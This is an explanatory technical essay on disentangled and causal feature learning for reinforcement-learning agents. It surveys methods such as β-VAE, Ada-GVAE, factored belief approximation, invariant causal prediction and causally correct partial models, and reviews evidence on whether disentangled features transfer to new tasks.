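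An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE usually has a larger value. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), the larger value limits how much information the features can hold and encourages them to separate the factors. The benefit varies. On images of a robot arm, Eastwood and colleagues measured a D of 0.46 for the β-VAE and 0.15 for the ordinary VAE, with similar informativeness. On images of a teapot, Eastwood and Williams had measured 0.66 and 0.67 respectively, using a linear probe. In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, higher values of β improved modularity but made the factors harder to predict with a simple model.

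Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, avoid the impossibility theorem by training on pairs of images that share some factors but not all. Two video frames of a robot arm taken shortly after each other are a natural example, because some joints will have moved and others won't. Nobody has to label which factors changed, or how many. Their method, Ada-GVAE, changes the β-VAE as follows:

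1. Encode both images, which gives two normal distributions for each feature.
2. For each feature i, compute the divergence δᵢ between its two distributions.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest δᵢ, and treat every feature below it as unchanged.
4. For each unchanged feature, replace both means by their average, and do the same with the variances.
5. Reconstruct both images from the resulting features, and train on the sum of the two β-VAE objectives.

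For example, suppose all standard deviations are 0.4, and the means of three features are 0.9, −0.5 and 0.2 for the first image and 1.0, −0.4 and 1.4 for the second. With equal variances, the divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ², which gives 0.03, 0.03 and 4.5. The threshold is about 2.3, so the first two features get the shared means 0.95 and −0.45, and only the third can describe how the images differ. If the encoder had spread the changed factor over all three features, averaging would have removed part of the change and made the reconstruction worse, which favours features that each follow one factor.

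The accompanying theorem shows why pairs help. Suppose exactly one factor differs in each pair. If the factors are re-mixed as in the impossibility proof, a change in one original factor appears as a change in several new ones, so the new description no longer fits the pairs. The theorem assumes that the factors are continuous, that each image determines them, and that the number of changed factors is fixed and known. It also assumes that, for every factor, there is some chance that it is the only one that stays constant in both of two randomly chosen pairs.

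Successive observations don't always meet this last condition. In the version of the corridor with a camera, the cell changes at every step, while the colour and the arm stay the same throughout an episode. The agent can therefore use pairs of successive images to separate colour and arm from the cell, but not from each other. To separate colour from arm, it would need pairs in which only one of the two differs, such as images from different episodes with the same wall colour.

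Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs from five datasets and compared them with 9,000 trained on single images. The adaptive methods were consistently more disentangled, especially when few factors changed, and β = 1 usually worked best. A related method that must be told which factor changed did better with this information, but got worse when other factors had also changed. These pairs came from artificially sampling the true factors, which gives much cleaner comparisons than an agent's own experience. Related methods use the order of observations or the effects of actions, as in *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026).

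### Two switches and a light

Eastwood and Williams assume that one can recover the factors from the data, and the theorem about pairs relies on the same assumption. This assumption often fails in partially observable environments. Features must then represent what the history reveals about the factors, and this information may not separate the way the factors do.

Suppose two switches in another room are each independently up or down with probability one half. They control a light that is on when they differ. The agent sees once that the light is off and later receives a reward of 1 if it correctly says whether the switches are in the same position.

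| First switch, second switch | Belief before | Belief after seeing the light off | Belief rebuilt from one probability per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| up, down | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| down, up | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| down, down | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The agent now knows that the switches are in the same position, but each switch on its own is still up with probability 0.5. Features that hold one probability per switch therefore stay at 0.5 and 0.5. An agent that relies on them has to guess and earns 0.5 on average, while an agent with the full belief earns 1.

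A single extra feature for whether the switches are the same or different would solve the problem. It holds a full bit about the true state and everything the task requires, but it gets no credit under the usual scores (DCI, MIG and modularity). Across many episodes, whether the light was on has no mutual information with either switch alone, so a probe that predicts one switch from this feature does no better than chance.

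With this third number, the agent can represent any belief about two switches, but a full belief about ten switches can take 1,023 numbers.

If learning one factor would not change what the agent believes about the others, the belief is a product, and one probability distribution per factor is enough to represent it. The corridor's belief is a product over ten cells, eight colours and two arms, so separate distributions need only 9 + 7 + 1 = 17 free numbers, whereas a full joint belief can need up to 159. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that a linear map can compress product beliefs in this way without loss, with a separate block of dimensions for each factor. The blocks are at right angles to each other, but a single neuron can still respond to several of them, so individual neurons need not be disentangled features.

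A belief that starts as a product over factors stays one if each factor has its own dynamics and its own observations. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that even when two agents influence each other through a shared record of outputs, beliefs about their internal states remain uncorrelated if they start that way. In the light example, the belief stops being a product because a single observation depends on both switches.

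### How large the error becomes

Storing separate beliefs anyway is an old idea. In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, first presented in 1998, Boyen and Koller (2013) analysed how much accuracy this loses. They point out that beliefs about interacting variables soon become fully correlated. In one of their examples, the variables start out independent and have few direct connections, but all are correlated by the third time step, and an observation makes this happen sooner.

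Their method divides the variables into clusters. At each step, it updates the belief by the usual rule, computes the distribution of each cluster, and keeps only the product of these distributions. They measure the error by the relative entropy between the true belief p and the approximation q,

D(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) ln( p(s) / q(s) ),

which is the same quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the two switches after the light, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

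One might expect such errors to pile up, but random changes in the world wear them away. Boyen and Koller define the mixing rate γ as the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states. If a switch flips with probability 0.1 at each step, the distributions after "up" and "down" are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which overlap by 0.2. They prove that each transition multiplies the error by at most 1 − γ. Observations don't increase it on average. If each approximation adds at most ε, the expected error is therefore never more than

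ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε / γ.

With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.05, however long the process runs.

Switches that never move have a mixing rate of zero, so the bound does not limit the error, and an agent that discards the correlation never recovers it. If each switch instead flips with probability 0.1 per step, the correct belief in "same" falls from 100% to 82% after one step and 55% after five, by which time little correlation remains to discard.

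The bound is much weaker when clusters interact. If each cluster depends on at most r others and influences at most q, the guaranteed rate drops to (γ/r)^q. For a model of freeway traffic with ten variables in two groups of five, this rate was 4 × 10⁻⁸, which makes the bound 25 million times ε. The measured error was far smaller, averaging 0.0007 with occasional peaks up to 0.065, and did not grow during the run. The error also depended heavily on the choice of clusters. Over eight runs, the two groups of five gave an average error of 0.0006, while three groups chosen without regard to the model's structure gave 0.13.

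A small relative entropy doesn't guarantee good decisions, and the same error may or may not reduce the agent's reward. If the agent with the switches had to name the position of the first switch, it would lose nothing by using separate probabilities, because the full belief also gives each position a 50% chance. Poupart and Boutilier, in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (2013), therefore choose which correlations to keep by bounding the reward that an agent could lose without them. *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs* (2013) reduces the computation this search requires. Both methods need a model of the environment and its rewards.

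The loss also depends on which factors describe the state. The position of the first switch and whether the two switches differ together determine the state and are likewise independent, each with probability one half. After the agent sees the light, it knows whether the switches differ, while the first switch's position still has probability 50%, so one probability for each factor preserves the whole belief. But flipping the first switch changes both factors, so they are not disentangled with respect to the switches themselves. If the light were only 80% reliable, a later glimpse of the second switch would also make these factors dependent, and one probability for each would no longer preserve the belief.

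## Causal features

The state of the two switches that control a light can be described by each switch's position, or by the first switch's position and whether the two differ. Statistics give no reason to prefer the first description, and the choice depends on the available actions. If the switches are flipped separately, each flip changes only one variable of the first description, whereas a lever that flipped both at once would change only one variable of the second. Causal criteria for features are based on what changes when something acts on the world.

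An *intervention* sets a variable regardless of what normally determines it. The notation do(x) distinguishes setting x from observing it. If the agent sees that the light is on, it knows that the switches differ, so P(differ | on) = 1. If it lights the bulb with a battery, it learns nothing about the switches, so P(differ | do(on)) = 0.5. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls these two activities seeing and doing. It adds a third, imagining, which covers questions such as whether the light would have been on if the first switch had been down.

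Researchers call features causal in three senses. The features may match the variables of a causal model, each with its own mechanism. They may match the causes of the reward. Or they may separate the parts of the state by whether the agent controls them and whether they affect the reward. In the corridor, these senses correspond to different variables, and *causal states*, the classes of histories that lead to the same predictions, retain yet another set.

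| Criterion | Cell | Rewarded arm | Wall colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables with their own mechanisms | yes | yes | yes |
| Causes of the reward | yes | yes | no |
| Variables the agent controls | yes | no | no |
| Causal states | yes | no | yes |

Causal states are classes that can be numbered in any order, and their definition doesn't require separate features for cell and colour.

### Variables with their own mechanisms

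A causal model consists of variables, arrows from each variable to its direct effects, and a mechanism for each variable, which gives its probabilities once its direct causes (its parents) have their values. The joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues propose that learned features should correspond to causal variables. They assume that the mechanisms are independent modules, so changing one leaves the others as they were, and knowing one reveals nothing about the others. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), this principle includes being able to intervene on each variable separately. A related assumption is that small changes in the world usually affect only a few mechanisms. For example, repainting the corridor leaves the cue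 as reliable as before.

Variables can be correlated even when the mechanisms that generate them are independent. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) gives altitude and temperature as an example. Higher places are colder, so the two are correlated, but a change in how many towns lie in the mountains would not change how altitude affects temperature.

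Forcing features to be independent can therefore mix the causal variables together. Let a be altitude and t temperature, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, jointly normal, with a correlation of −0.8. The features a + t and a − t have covariance Var(a) − Var(t) = 0, and because they are jointly normal, they are independent. A method that requires independence will favour these mixtures over altitude and temperature. If a heater then warms the air in one valley, both features change, although the altitude doesn't. Another independent pair is altitude and the difference between the temperature and its expected value at that altitude, but an agent whose reward depends on temperature would need both features to compute it. The penalty in the β-VAE carries this risk because it pulls the features towards independent normal distributions.

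### Causes of the reward

An agent may need only the variables that cause its reward. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) look for these variables by comparing environments. The environments share hidden states, transitions and rewards but produce different observations, for instance because the lighting or camera angle differs. Each observation is still enough to identify the hidden state, as in any block MDP.

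The method builds on invariant causal prediction (Peters et al., 2016), which searches for variables whose relation to a target stays the same in every environment. Suppose the original corridor exists in two buildings, with only red and blue walls. In the first building, red goes with a reward on the left, and blue with a reward on the right, 90% of the time. In the second, this holds only 40% of the time. The cue is 80% reliable in both. An agent trained only in the first building does best by following the colour, but then earns only 0.4 in the second. Data from both buildings show that the relation between colour and reward changes, while the one between cue and reward doesn't.

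Predicting future rewards requires the indirect causes of the reward as well as the direct ones. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but future rewards also depend on how fast both are changing. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues therefore find the causes of the reward, then the causes of those variables one step earlier, and repeat this until they find no new variables. They prove that the resulting set meets the conditions for bisimulation in every environment of the family.

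In a test with three variables, the method kept x₁ and x₂ and discarded x₃, which affected neither of them. The researchers set x₃ to unusual values in new environments. The error of a linear predictor that used only x₁ and x₂ did not increase in these environments. A predictor that used all three variables had put some weight on x₃, and its error grew with the size of the change in x₃.

The search takes time exponential in the number of variables, assumes linear relations and needs the variables as input. For images, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues instead trained a network to predict rewards and later observations, while also training its features to prevent a classifier from identifying which environment an image came from. After training on two environments that differed in background colour, the network predicted more accurately on new backgrounds than a model trained on the pooled data without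 this objective. But the features form a single block, and the training does not require each cause to have its own feature.

The criterion can reject a useful feature when the state is hidden. In the corridor, the hidden arm causes both the cue and the reward, so the cue predicts the reward without causing it. In a third building, where 80% of rewards are on the left, a reading of "left" is correct with probability 0.64 / 0.68, or 94%, compared with 80% in the other two. The relation between cue and reward is therefore no longer invariant, and the cue fails the test even though it is the agent's only information about the arm. The block assumption excludes such cases.

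### Using actions to find variables

An agent's own actions intervene on the world, so it doesn't have to rely on differences between environments. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) uses these interventions to recover the variables that an agent can control separately. In the paper's example, a lamp has one switch for power and another for the colour of the light, and both properties occasionally change by themselves. The agent can isolate the power variable by comparing what happens after it presses the power switch with what happens after it does nothing.

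Suppose each property changes by itself in 5% of steps, and pressing the power switch raises the chance that the power changes to 95%. If the power changes and the colour doesn't, the ratio of the probabilities with and without the press is

(0.95 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95) = 19.

If the colour changes as well, the ratio is (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05), which is also 19. The colour cancels out. In general, if action a affects only the variable sⱼ, and a₀ is the action of doing nothing, then

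T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀) = Tⱼ(sⱼ′ | s, a) / Tⱼ(sⱼ′ | s, a₀).

The left side contains only observations, such as images, and the right side contains only the variable that the action affects. Any distortion from turning states into images is the same in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels too.

Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF) trains a network to compute features from images, together with a model in which each next feature contributes its own term to the prediction. Two training objectives are to pick out the true next features from a set of alternatives and to infer which action the agent took. Rotated features could satisfy both objectives equally well, so ACF adds a third objective, which is to distinguish the effects of each action from those of doing nothing.

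The accompanying theorem guarantees one feature per controllable variable, up to order and a reversible rescaling. It assumes that each image determines the state, that the states are continuous, and that, for every variable, some action has an effect clearly different from doing nothing. The learned solution must also be sparse, meaning that each action's effect appears in at most one feature. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that training favours such solutions but don't prove it.

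The experiments with ACF used images from three small environments. In Taxi, a taxi picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations. In FourRooms, an agent turns and moves through connected rooms, and in DoorKey it must fetch a key and open a door. To score the features, a network was trained to predict each true variable from each single feature, and features were matched to variables. Perfect separation would give an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 1 for the matched pairs and 0 for the strongest unmatched ones.

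ACF did better than three earlier methods in all three environments, though its scores were not perfect. In DoorKey, the hardest environment, it scored 0.57 for matched pairs and 0.25 for unmatched ones. Without the contrast between acting and doing nothing, the scores were 0.51 and 0.24. The 0.06 difference in the matched score is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.08 between training runs without the contrast, so this comparison is only weak evidence for the paper's central idea. Removing the objective of recognising the next features lowered the matched score much more, to 0.20.

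Taxi shows why a perfect score may be impossible. The passenger moves only inside the taxi, so the passenger's and taxi's positions are correlated. If the passenger is in the taxi half the time and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere on the map, the correlation is 0.5, and a perfect feature for the taxi's position still explains 25% of the variance in the passenger's. FourRooms is difficult because "forward" changes the agent's horizontal or vertical position depending on which way it faces. This caused problems for all the earlier methods, especially one that assumed the same pattern of effects everywhere.

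ACF didn't recover the door's vertical position in DoorKey because no action moves the door, but the agent still needs to know that position. In the corridor, features limited to what the agent controls would, like those from an inverse model, include the agent's cell but omit the rewarded arm, and the agent would earn 0.5.

### Sorting by control and reward

*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFactor, a method that keeps all the state variables but separates them into four blocks, according to whether they are controllable and whether they are relevant to reward. A variable is controllable if the agent's last action directly affects it, and relevant to reward if a chain of causes leads from it to a present or future reward.

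| | Affects reward | Does not affect reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | the car's speed, position and direction | the music playing in the car |
| **Not controllable** | other cars, the weather | distant scenery |

The corridor's cell belongs in the top left, the rewarded arm in the bottom left and the wall colour in the bottom right. The top right is empty, but the wall colour would belong there if there were a switch that changed it.

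These definitions refer to arrows in a causal model, which an agent can't observe. Liu and colleagues translate them into statistical tests, assuming that the dependencies in the data match the arrows. A variable is controllable exactly when it depends on the last action, given the previous state. It is relevant to reward exactly when it depends on the total future reward, given the last two actions and the previous values of the relevant variables. The two blocks in the left column together form the smallest set of variables sufficient for choosing actions.

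This contradicts an earlier method, Denoised MDP, which chose actions using only the controllable, relevant block, so a driver following it would ignore the weather. Denoised MDP also assumed that the blocks change independently. But when a driver cuts into a lane, nearby cars have to react, so variables the driver doesn't directly control depend on ones the driver does.

Liu and colleagues prove that one can identify each block up to a reversible transformation, even if the blocks influence each other and the observations depend on them nonlinearly. Each learned block then contains information from only one true block, but the variables within it may remain mixed. For example, IFactor could combine the car's speed and position into two features that each depend on both. Its features are disentangled only if each block counts as a single factor. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) narrows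 this ambiguity for the block that matters to the task. Under its assumptions, the learned block matches the true one up to an affine map, so each learned variable is a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant.

### Recovering the state up to rotation

Two theorems from 2026 about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) leave even less ambiguity. JEPAs are networks that learn by predicting the features of one observation from those of another, without reconstructing images. One version, LeJEPA, makes the features of successive observations as similar as possible while keeping their overall distribution standard normal, which prevents the features from becoming constant or duplicating one another.

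Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider a state z of N independent, normally distributed variables that all drift at the same rate,

zₜ₊₁ = ρ zₜ + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh normal noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an unknown nonlinear function of z. They prove that the average squared distance between successive features can't fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and reaches this minimum only if the features equal Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

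The proof works because transforming a variable nonlinearly makes it less predictable. With ρ = 0.9, a feature equal to one of the variables has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value. A purely quadratic feature has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and a purely cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinear part therefore increases the distance. Rotations don't change the distance, because all directions are equally predictable.

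Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and an unchanging distribution, only those with normally distributed states guarantee this result. They compared normal and non-normal states using images of a robot arm with two joints. A linear function of the joint angles explained 95% of the variance in the features when the angles were sampled from the normal process with ρ = 0.99, but never more than 50% when the images came from an agent moving the arm towards goals. The agent's data showed the same kind of arm in the same kind of images, but the angles were not normally distributed and the two joints changed at different rates.

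That theorem doesn't include actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, add them by letting the state follow

zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + B aₜ + noise,

and training a second network to predict the next features from the current ones and the action. They prove that the features again equal Qz, and that the network learns the correct effect of every action in these rotated coordinates, if the data meet two conditions.

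One condition limits how much predictability can vary across directions in the state space. A direction's predictability is the share of the next state's variance along it that the current state and action explain, and the smallest share must exceed the square of the largest. If two variables have shares of 0.9 and 0.5, the condition fails because the square of 0.9 is 0.81. A quadratic function of the first variable is then easier to predict than the second, and the network may learn that function instead. With shares of 0.9 and 0.85, this can't happen. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in experiments the errors changed smoothly around the point where it stops holding.

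The other condition is that actions must vary in every direction even when the state is the same. Suppose an agent always chooses a = −0.5z, and the next state is 0.4z on average. This fits a world with A = 0.9 and B = 1, but also one with A = 0.4 and B = 0, where actions have no effect. No amount of such data can distinguish the two. A little randomness in the actions is enough in principle, but the learned model can still have large errors. If the random part of the action has standard deviation σ, some models have a squared error 1/σ² times larger on freely varied actions than on the training data, or 100 times larger when σ = 0.1. In simulations, planners trained on data with little action variation chose action sequences that ended far from where the model predicted, and more variation nearly eliminated the error.

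Both theorems require observations that reveal the whole state, so neither applies to the corridor. Zhang, Guan and colleagues leave partially observed and nonlinear dynamics to future work.

### What a rotation preserves

Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with a rotated state gives the same best plan, at the same cost, as planning with the true state if rotation doesn't change the cost function. Distance to a goal meets this condition when the agent uses the same network to compute the features of the state and the goal, because rotating two points together doesn't change the distance between them.

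Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, give an example where this isn't enough. A household robot has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. Let c and k be the positions of the cup and knife along the table, and let the learned features be f₁ = (c + k)/√2 and f₂ = (c − k)/√2. Sliding the cup by one unit moves the features from (0, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), a distance of 1, the same as in the true state. But a controller that changes f₁ alone by 0.71 moves both objects by half a unit.

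The cost may also treat the objects differently. Suppose moving the knife is ten times as bad as moving the cup, so the cost is c² + 10k². Moving the cup by one unit costs 1, and moving the knife by one unit costs 10. A planner that applied the same formula to the features would compute f₁² + 10f₂² and get 5.5 for both moves. An agent can avoid this by learning its cost function from experience with the features, because 10k² can be written as 5(f₁ − f₂)². The rotation is mainly a problem when part of the agent must act on single features or has a built-in cost function written for the true variables.

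By the usual scores, these two features are completely entangled, and their statistics alone can't reveal the right rotation. DSReg instead searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies of observations on features. Suppose the cup's position affects sensors 1, 2 and 3, and the knife's affects sensors 3 and 4. One feature per object then gives five dependencies, while the two mixed features, which each affect all four sensors, give eight.

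Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every variable up to order and sign if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and no effects cancel out. In experiments on rendered images, the method came close to a rotation fitted with the true labels. They have not tested it on a physical robot. The condition on observed quantities may be hard to meet. If a cup can be anywhere in a picture, its horizontal and vertical positions can each affect every pixel, so the method could not distinguish them using raw pixels alone. It can use other observed quantities, but someone has to choose them.

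Even with the rotation resolved, the features describe a state but not what causes what. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, point out that LeJEPA does not by itself specify causal variables, their mechanisms or the targets of interventions. They also state that a prediction that takes the action into account describes the action's effect if the data contain each action in every relevant situation and either the agent chose its actions at random or the features include every common cause of action and outcome. Otherwise, the prediction only describes what tends to follow the action.

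### Wrong plans from hidden common causes

An agent can violate this condition with its own data. Many agents save computation by using a *partial model*, which predicts rewards from the current situation and a sequence of future actions without predicting the observations in between. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that such models can lead to wrong plans.

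In one example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest. In the forest it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability, and can hug it or run away. Hugging the teddy gives 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The best policy in the forest is to hug only teddies, which earns 0.5 on average, so the agent should stay at home.

Suppose the agent has learned to recognise the bears, and 95% of its past hugs went to teddies. A partial model trained on this experience predicts a reward of

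0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925

for "visit the forest, then hug". The correct value for an agent that commits to this plan is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. The planner compares 0.925 with 0.6 and goes to the forest. It makes this mistake whenever more than 73% of past hugs went to teddies, so the better the agent's past behaviour, the more the model exaggerates.

The type of bear is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the reward that the model leaves out. The model has learned p(reward | forest, hug), where the hug is evidence that the bear is a teddy. Planning requires p(reward | do(forest), do(hug)), because choosing to hug the bear gives no evidence about its type. The same problem arises in the corridor if a partial model starts before the agent reads the cue. The model predicts a reward of 0.8 for walking to the junction and turning left, because in the data the agent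 mostly turned left after a "left" cue. An agent that decided in advance to turn left would earn 0.5.

The model doesn't need to predict the whole missing observation to correct this. It is enough to include a variable through which the observation influences the action, which statisticians call a backdoor variable. If z is this variable, x the action and y the reward, then

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(z) p(y | z, x).

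Rezende and colleagues suggest using the action the agent intended before random exploration sometimes replaced it. Suppose the agent intends to hug every teddy and run from every grizzly, and meets each half the time. Hugging gives 1 when the agent intended to hug, and −0.5 when it intended to run but hugged at random. The model now correctly predicts 0.25 for always hugging and 0.5 for following the intention, and the planner stays at home. The correction depends on exploration, since an agent that always carried out its intentions would never learn what happens when it hugs a grizzly.

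In the bear task, exhaustive search with the uncorrected model kept choosing the forest, but with the corrected model it solved the task. On a small version of Pac-Man, both planners that Rezende and colleagues tried also received less reward with the uncorrected model. In a three-dimensional T-maze with food in a random arm, the corrected model correctly predicted food at the end of about half of its simulated walks, while the uncorrected model predicted food too often. MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, also uses a partial model, but other parts of its design reduce the harm.

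Correct planning in these cases doesn't require disentangled features or features for all the variables of a causal model. The intended action is a single feature that carries information about bears only through their effect on the action the policy chooses. It corrects for changes in the agent's policy, but not for other changes to the environment.

The remedy also requires the agent to have access to its own decision process. When an agent learns from records of other people's decisions, those records may omit the reasons for them. For example, Rezende and colleagues mention that a model of medical data could learn that leaving hospital makes patients healthier. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that hidden confounding sometimes cannot be removed completely, although methods that reduce it have improved policies learned from medical data.

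## Do these criteria predict reuse?

Features are reusable if an agent that learned them on one task learns faster or performs better on another. What this requires of the features depends on what changes between the two tasks. The corridor can change in at least five ways:

| What changes | Example in the corridor | What the features need |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | the walls have a colour the agent has never seen | a cue reading that does not vary with the colour |
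| Correlation | red walls used to go with a reward on the left, and no longer do | a cue reading that the policy can use without the colour |
| Reward | the agent now has to stop in the fifth cell | a count of cells |
| Dynamics | "left" and "right" swap their effects | information that still matters once the agent has learned the new effects |
| Scale | the agent starts 100 cells from the junction | familiar values in unfamiliar places |

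In a zero-shot test, the agent gets no training on the new task. In other tests, researchers freeze the features and train a new policy on them. Most experiments so far compute the features from one or a few images, so they provide little evidence about features that summarise a long history.

### New appearance

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, ran zero-shot tests with a three-jointed robot finger that moves a cube in a bowl. They first trained 240 encoders, each with ten features, on simulated images in which seven factors vary: the three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. Half of the encoders were β-VAEs and half were Ada-GVAEs, which learn from pairs of images.

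The researchers then froze the encoders and trained policies either to reach the cube or to push it to a goal. The policies received the joint angles and speeds directly, so the features mainly had to supply the cube's position. The researchers trained 20 reaching policies for every encoder and ten pushing policies for each of 96 encoders, then repeated the training with a penalty on the policy's weights, for a total of 11,520 policies.

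The encoders trained on cubes in eight colours, but the policies trained on only four of those colours. The tests ran the policies on the other four colours, on colours that were new to the encoders too, on a sphere in place of the cube, and on a real robot.

Among the fully trained reaching policies, those with more disentangled features did slightly better on the four held-out colours. The rank correlation between disentanglement and reward was 0.21 for MIG and 0.12 for DCI. Disentanglement had no significant correlation with reward for colours that were new to the encoders.

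Even the weak link may have had another cause, because the more disentangled features were also more informative. Suppose policies succeed 90% of the time with accurate features and 70% of the time with inaccurate ones, and disentanglement makes no difference. If 80% of the disentangled sets are accurate but only 40% of the entangled ones are, the disentangled sets will average 86% success and the entangled ones 78%. Disentanglement then appears to help only because informativeness is a confounder.

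Träuble and colleagues adjusted for this as follows:

1. For each encoder, train small networks to predict the seven factors from its features, using 10,000 labelled images, and record how accurate they are.
2. Find the five encoders with the most similar accuracy and average the rewards that policies earned with them. This is the reward to expect from the accuracy alone.
3. Subtract it from the reward that policies actually earned with the encoder in question.
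4. Correlate what is left with the disentanglement score.

In the invented example, the adjustment would leave nothing for any encoder. In the experiment, it reduced the correlation with reward from 0.21 to 0.10 for MIG and from 0.12 to 0.01 for DCI. Träuble and colleagues concluded that disentanglement by itself did not seem useful for this kind of generalization. Modularity's correlation with reward was −0.30, and the adjustment barely changed it.

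However, the adjustment may remove too much. A small network's accuracy at predicting the factors after 10,000 examples depends both on whether the features contain the factors and on how easy they are to extract. If disentanglement makes the factors easier to extract, and this helps policies, then adjusting for accuracy also removes a real benefit of disentanglement. The result therefore supports the narrower conclusion that when the factors are equally easy to predict from two sets of features, the more disentangled set doesn't transfer better.

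A neural network may also be able to unmix its inputs so easily that it gains nothing from separate features. The penalty on the policy's weights tested this by pushing the weights in the first layer towards zero, which should favour a policy that uses a few relevant features and not the one for colour. The penalty improved performance on new colours, but performance still had no clear link with disentanglement.

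A test that needs less computation predicted transfer much better. The small networks learn to predict the factors from images with one set of colours, then are tested on images with other colours. The score excludes the colour factor itself. For reaching with colours new to the encoders, the score's rank correlation with the reward was 0.80, or 0.59 after adjusting for ordinary accuracy. Training a reaching policy takes about 1,000 times as much computation as this test.

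Accuracy measured without a change of colours predicted rewards only for colours that the encoders had seen. How well features capture the relevant part of the true state therefore predicts transfer in this task, but only when measured under the conditions of the new task. This requires some labelled images from those conditions.

The same kind of score also worked for choosing policies for the real robot. Träuble and colleagues chose 50 policies whose encoders scored well on real images, and about 80% of these policies brought the finger within 5 cm of a green or blue cube without training on the real robot. Adding noise to the images during the encoders' training also helped. Replacing the cube with a sphere reduced success surprisingly little, although the encoders had seen only cubes. The average success score for spheres in familiar colours was 95%.

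### Changed correlations

In *DARLA*, Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) had earlier found a stronger link between disentanglement and transfer. In their main experiment, the agent collects objects in a three-dimensional room with either green or pink walls. Cans and balloons give a reward of 1, and hats and cakes give −1. During training, balloons and cakes appear in both rooms, but cans and hats appear only in the green one. In the zero-shot test, the agent has to collect cans and avoid hats in the pink room.

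An agent whose features mix object and room may learn that a can in a green room is good without learning anything about cans in pink rooms. If the object has a separate feature, the agent can ignore the walls. Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE on images of every object in every room, then froze it before the agent learned to collect anything. The encoder's training therefore included cans in pink rooms, although the policy's training did not.

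The agent sees only what is in front of it, so the task is partially observable. But the encoder processes one image at a time, and any memory is in the part of the agent that learns to act.

In most tests, the agent with disentangled features did better than otherwise identical agents with a less disentangled VAE or an ordinary autoencoder. The tests included getting a robot arm to reach objects when the colours and camera angles were new, and transferring that arm from simulation to reality. The median improvement over standard agents, which learn their features along with the task, was 2.7-fold. But when Higgins and colleagues let the agent adjust its features while learning the task, transfer became much worse with the A3C learning algorithm, though it remained very good with DQN.

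They then trained encoders with different values of β and compared the agents' rewards in the pink room with the encoders' disentanglement scores. The correlation was 0.6, so the scores accounted for 36% of the variance in rewards.

But this score is a nonstandard measure. It is the accuracy of linear classifiers that predict the room and the object from the features, trained on four of the eight combinations and tested on the other four. Higgins and colleagues found that it agreed well with their visual inspection of what each feature represented. They acknowledge that it measures disentanglement only "up to linearity". Features rotated by 45 degrees can therefore score as well as features that represent the room and the object separately.

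The score is very similar to the low-compute test of Träuble and colleagues. Both involve training a simple predictor of the factors under one set of conditions and checking whether it still works under another. The correlation of 0.6 may therefore be evidence for this kind of test, and for disentanglement only to the extent that disentangled features pass it more often.

Informativeness could also explain the correlation, because β affects both how disentangled the features are and what they contain. With the ordinary β-VAE, values of β high enough to separate the factors also made the objects disappear from the reconstructions. An agent with such features can't tell a can from a hat in either room. Higgins and colleagues solved this problem by comparing images with their reconstructions using another network's features instead of pixel by pixel, but encoders trained with different values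 of β may still have differed in how accurately they recorded the objects.

This explanation can hold even though the disentangled encoder kept less information about the images than the entangled one. The disentangled encoder used 20 of its 32 features in the room task and 8 in the robot task, while the entangled encoder used all 32. But Träuble and colleagues adjust for information about the factors, not total information, and an encoder can drop textures and shadows while recording the type of object more accurately. The disentangled features also led to higher final rewards on the original task, where no correlation had changed, as one would expect if they were more informative about the objects. Settling the matter would require comparing encoders that predict room and object equally well on familiar combinations, which Higgins and colleagues did not do.

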